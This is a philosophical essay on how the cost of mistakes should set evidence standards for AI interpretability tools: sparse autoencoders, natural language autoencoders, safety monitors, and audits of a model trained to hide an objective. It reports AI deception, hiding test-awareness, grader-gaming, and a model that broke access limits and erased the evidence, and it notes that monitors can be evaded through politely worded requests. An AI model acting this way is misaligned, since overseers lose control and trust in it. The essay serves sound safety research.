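In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid considering how bad a mistake would be when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to judge whether it is strong enough, and worse mistakes call for stronger evidence. For example, we want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

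Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier steps of research. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour will tend to overstate the danger, and counting none will tend to understate it. The consequences of both errors therefore matter before anyone has a result to accept or reject.

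Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on imperfect evidence.

We can write the trade-off as a formula. Let F be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out false, and M the cost of failing to act on one that is true. If the claim has probability *p*, acting on it has the lower expected cost when:

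*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If following a false lead wastes a day of work and ignoring a true one loses 19 days, it makes sense to follow any lead with more than a 5 percent chance of being right. If wrongly declaring a model safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly delaying it, the company should be more than 99.9 percent sure the model is safe before declaring it so.

The formula gives the level of confidence we need, but it doesn't specify which claim we need to be confident in. An instrumentalist can take *p* to be the probability that a prediction will come true, and a realist can take it to be the probability that a description is close to the truth. High stakes alone therefore don't favour realism. For each use, we have to work out which claim the action depends on.

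### Suggesting hypotheses

Concepts need the least truth when they are used to suggest hypotheses that someone then checks by other means. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Google DeepMind's team did, that SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind. For example, an SAE trained on headlines can give a researcher a list of concepts that nobody has named yet and that might predict how many people will read an article.

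Suppose the SAE direction labelled "protest" is more active on popular headlines but actually responds to short, urgent sentences. The researcher can collect new headlines, mark which ones are about protests, and check whether those are more popular. If they aren't, she has lost some time.

This use requires little truth, as a case from Anthropic shows. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined these cases with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into sentences. In one case, the sentences described the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and long before the model wrote any Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model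 still answered in Russian.

They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Those examples then became the evidence for their case, which would have held even if the NLA had described the activations badly.

A bad tool may never suggest the right hypothesis, and this failure is harder to notice, so the researcher may stop looking too early. Low standards for a tool are also reasonable only if someone can test its hypotheses later. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. They point out that a hypothesis is not justified without an independent test.

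### Monitoring for a known behaviour

A monitor flags or passes each case as it arrives, usually before anyone has looked at it. If researchers have labelled examples of the behaviour, they can measure how often the monitor is wrong.

Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Kantamneni and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers used either the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B or the feature strengths that an SAE computed from those activations. The SAE added no predictive power, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. In another study, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat an SAE, including a linear probe and just asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because an SAE's reconstruction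 of an activation contains less information than the original. Someone who only wants to detect a concept therefore has little reason to care whether the SAE has found the model's real units.

A company that uses a monitor needs to know its error rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 of them and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. The company has to decide whether its staff can review about 10,000 alarms and whether it can accept five misses. It can decide this without knowing what the monitor's direction represents.

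If the direction represents something else, the error rates may stop applying. Suppose it responds to hostile language, which most of the labelled harmful requests happened to contain. The monitor will miss harmful requests that are politely worded, and people who want to get past it will learn to word theirs that way. Linear probes have failed on unfamiliar data in a similar way. The instrumentalist's remedy is to keep measuring, but this works only if someone continues to label new requests and notices the misses before they do serious harm.

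### Explaining why a model did something

An explanation names a cause. Researchers seldom have a list of true causes to check it against, but they can test what it predicts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, traced the error to the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min". When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 answers in 30 to 1.

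They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such effects. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the agents' predictions for either model in the study. The NLA's sentences almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did alter the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time.

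Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering or patching, because an agent that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore concerns tools that only read activations.

NLAs are the most fluent of these tools. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from these passages alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, explains that the reconstructor is necessary because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate".

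The passages contain made-up details. After reading a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. The researchers recommend reading the passages for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

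Šekrst and Geld think the problem is more fundamental than invented details. A description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. For example, a passage might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. An auditor wants to know the second part, but replacing it with a false statement about the model's purpose might hardly change the score.

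Two results support them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports earlier work by Chalnev on a similar method, whose explanations could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with long training the verbalizers got worse at some tasks, even though reconstruction kept improving. For example, they got worse at naming a plausible technique behind the answer to a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out any steps. After the first fifth of training, they also got no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

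Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another language model reward true ones and penalize false ones. But such a judge can only reward claims it can check, which are mostly about the text, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model's reasons.

Editing the passages gives a stronger test. In one experiment, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's passages, rebuilt the activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but doubt that it must be a belief, because a representation of the instructions would respond to steering in the same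 way.

An explanation can be useful as a warning and still lead people to the wrong remedy. In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's passages mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Passages from earlier points in the response suggested that the model had worked out 491 by itself and was relying on that result. A separate method, which traces how SAE features affect the answer, supported this second account. A team that believed the model had planned to deceive the user might have trained it to be more honest without changing its habit of ignoring tools.

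So an explanation has to be right about the cause people will act on, which researchers can often test by intervening. It can leave out much else. Šekrst and Geld also want the standard to be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. In exploratory work, they would accept some invented claims if researchers report the rate and separate statements that identify an activation from statements about its purpose. In an audit, they would require a statement about purpose to pass an intervention test before it is recorded.

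### A model with a known secret

Researchers can also test explanations on a model that they trained to have a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 odd preferences shared by all such reward models, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

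Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using the training data, SAEs and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents and different sets of tools, because the earlier successes had depended heavily on access to the training data. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its habits were documented errors of reward models. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help, although the SAE dictionary contained directions for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

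The NLA's success is hard to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, and so had indirectly learned about the Oxford study too. Its mentions of the study may sometimes have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This difference doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe. One could check by giving the same verbalizer activations from a version of Haiku that was not trained on the documents.

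The contrast with the tests by Karvonen and colleagues may also be due to how much the prompt reveals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations hold information that the input doesn't. A planted secret meets this condition, but the cause of an ordinary mistake, such as a parameter called "max", is often visible in the prompt.

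### Showing that something is absent

Researchers need only one clear case to show that a model can deceive, but to show that it won't, they need a claim about every situation it may meet, including untested ones.

Testing behaviour can't settle this if the bad behaviour is rare. If 300 tests drawn from ordinary use turn up no deception, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Suppose the model deceives people only in a situation that arises once in ten million conversations. Ten thousand tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of including that situation, but it would arise about 100 times in a billion conversations.

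Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way round this in 2022. If researchers could list all of a model's features and check each one, they might be able to rule out dangerous behaviour without testing every situation. The argument needs three premises:

- The list includes every feature that could contribute to the behaviour.
- Each label is correct in all the situations that matter.
- No combination of harmless features produces the behaviour, and neither does anything in the network that isn't a feature.

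A list can be very useful and still fail all of these. Someone going through the SAE for the altered Haiku would have found a direction for chocolate in recipes and judged it harmless, because the dictionary lacked the concept that connected the habits.

Listing most of the features isn't enough either. SAEs tend to learn common features first, so a feature that matters only in rare situations will probably be among the last they learn. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers speculated that a model might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million directions in their largest dictionary. And if a model pursues a goal without representing it, as a bacterium pursues reproduction, even a complete list of its features could omit the goal.

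An NLA's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They read the NLA's passages for 50 randomly chosen positions in each answer and flagged the answer if any passage mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of answers on 10 of 16 sets of tests, including 7 where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they flagged suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. Even passages from positions next to the model's own remarks about being tested did not mention it. The researchers conclude that the measure is good for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

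The choice of what to count affects such results, as it did with Douglas's slides. A grader that wrongly flags one passage in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 5 percent of answers if it reads 50 passages for each. Reading fewer passages would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. The misses matter more to someone trying to show that suspicion is absent.

### What system cards claim

Anthropic's audits of its models have used interpretability mainly to find problems. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through limits on its access to a computer and then removed the evidence, and an NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

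Interpretability has also made some good test results less reassuring. In ordinary tests of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, fewer than 1 percent of transcripts mentioned an evaluation. But All Things How reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of the alignment assessment, noted that the authors had worked under time pressure and that questions about these results remained open.

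The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This is weaker than saying the model has none, because it reports only what the assessment found. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one judgement to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

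*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading posted on an online forum, praises the card for being open about its limits but finds some of its verdicts too confident. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the card's estimate of how often the model recognises tests is too low. The models that graded the results also came largely from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may have agreed because they shared its assumptions. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

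### Are untested conditions just a harder prediction?

An instrumentalist can say that assurance is still a matter of prediction. "This model won't deceive anyone in a situation we never tested" is a prediction, and on this view a true account of the mechanism would be valuable only because it made such predictions more reliable. Researchers can measure a method's reliability by building models that deceive under a secret condition and counting how often testers using the method, who don't know the condition, find it. This would give the method an error rate, just as a monitor has one.

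This is worth doing, but it assumes that models with planted secrets resemble models that develop problems on their own, and there is already evidence that success may not carry over. Karvonen and colleagues chose SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles because all three had helped in audits of models with planted behaviours, but none of them helped with behaviours that had arisen naturally. Their task also differed from those audits, so the tools might still catch a natural deception, but the result shows that an error rate from planted cases can't simply be applied to others.

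The realist answers that we need to know the mechanism. An engineer who knows how a lift's safety brake works can say what the lift will do if its cable snaps, even if that cable has never snapped. Similarly, the researchers who worked out how their small network adds numbers on a clock face could guarantee a limit on one of its errors without running the network on every input.

But the engineer also has to know that nothing will jam the brake. The guarantee for the small network came from its exact weights and included a limit on what the explanation left out. An approximately true description of a language model gives no such limit. If an NLA recovers 80 percent of an activation's variance, the other 20 percent could contain whatever makes the model behave differently in a new situation. The realist is right that extrapolating from a mechanism requires truths about it, but one of those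 truths must be that the omitted parts won't change the outcome. The instrumentalist can call this a prediction, but she would need the same evidence for it.

Nobody has that evidence for a large language model. A company that can't become more confident can still reduce the harm a mistake would do, for instance by limiting which computers a model can reach or by requiring a person to approve its riskier actions. If these limits made a wrong verdict of "safe" 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, instead of 999 times, the confidence required would fall from 99.9 to 95 percent.
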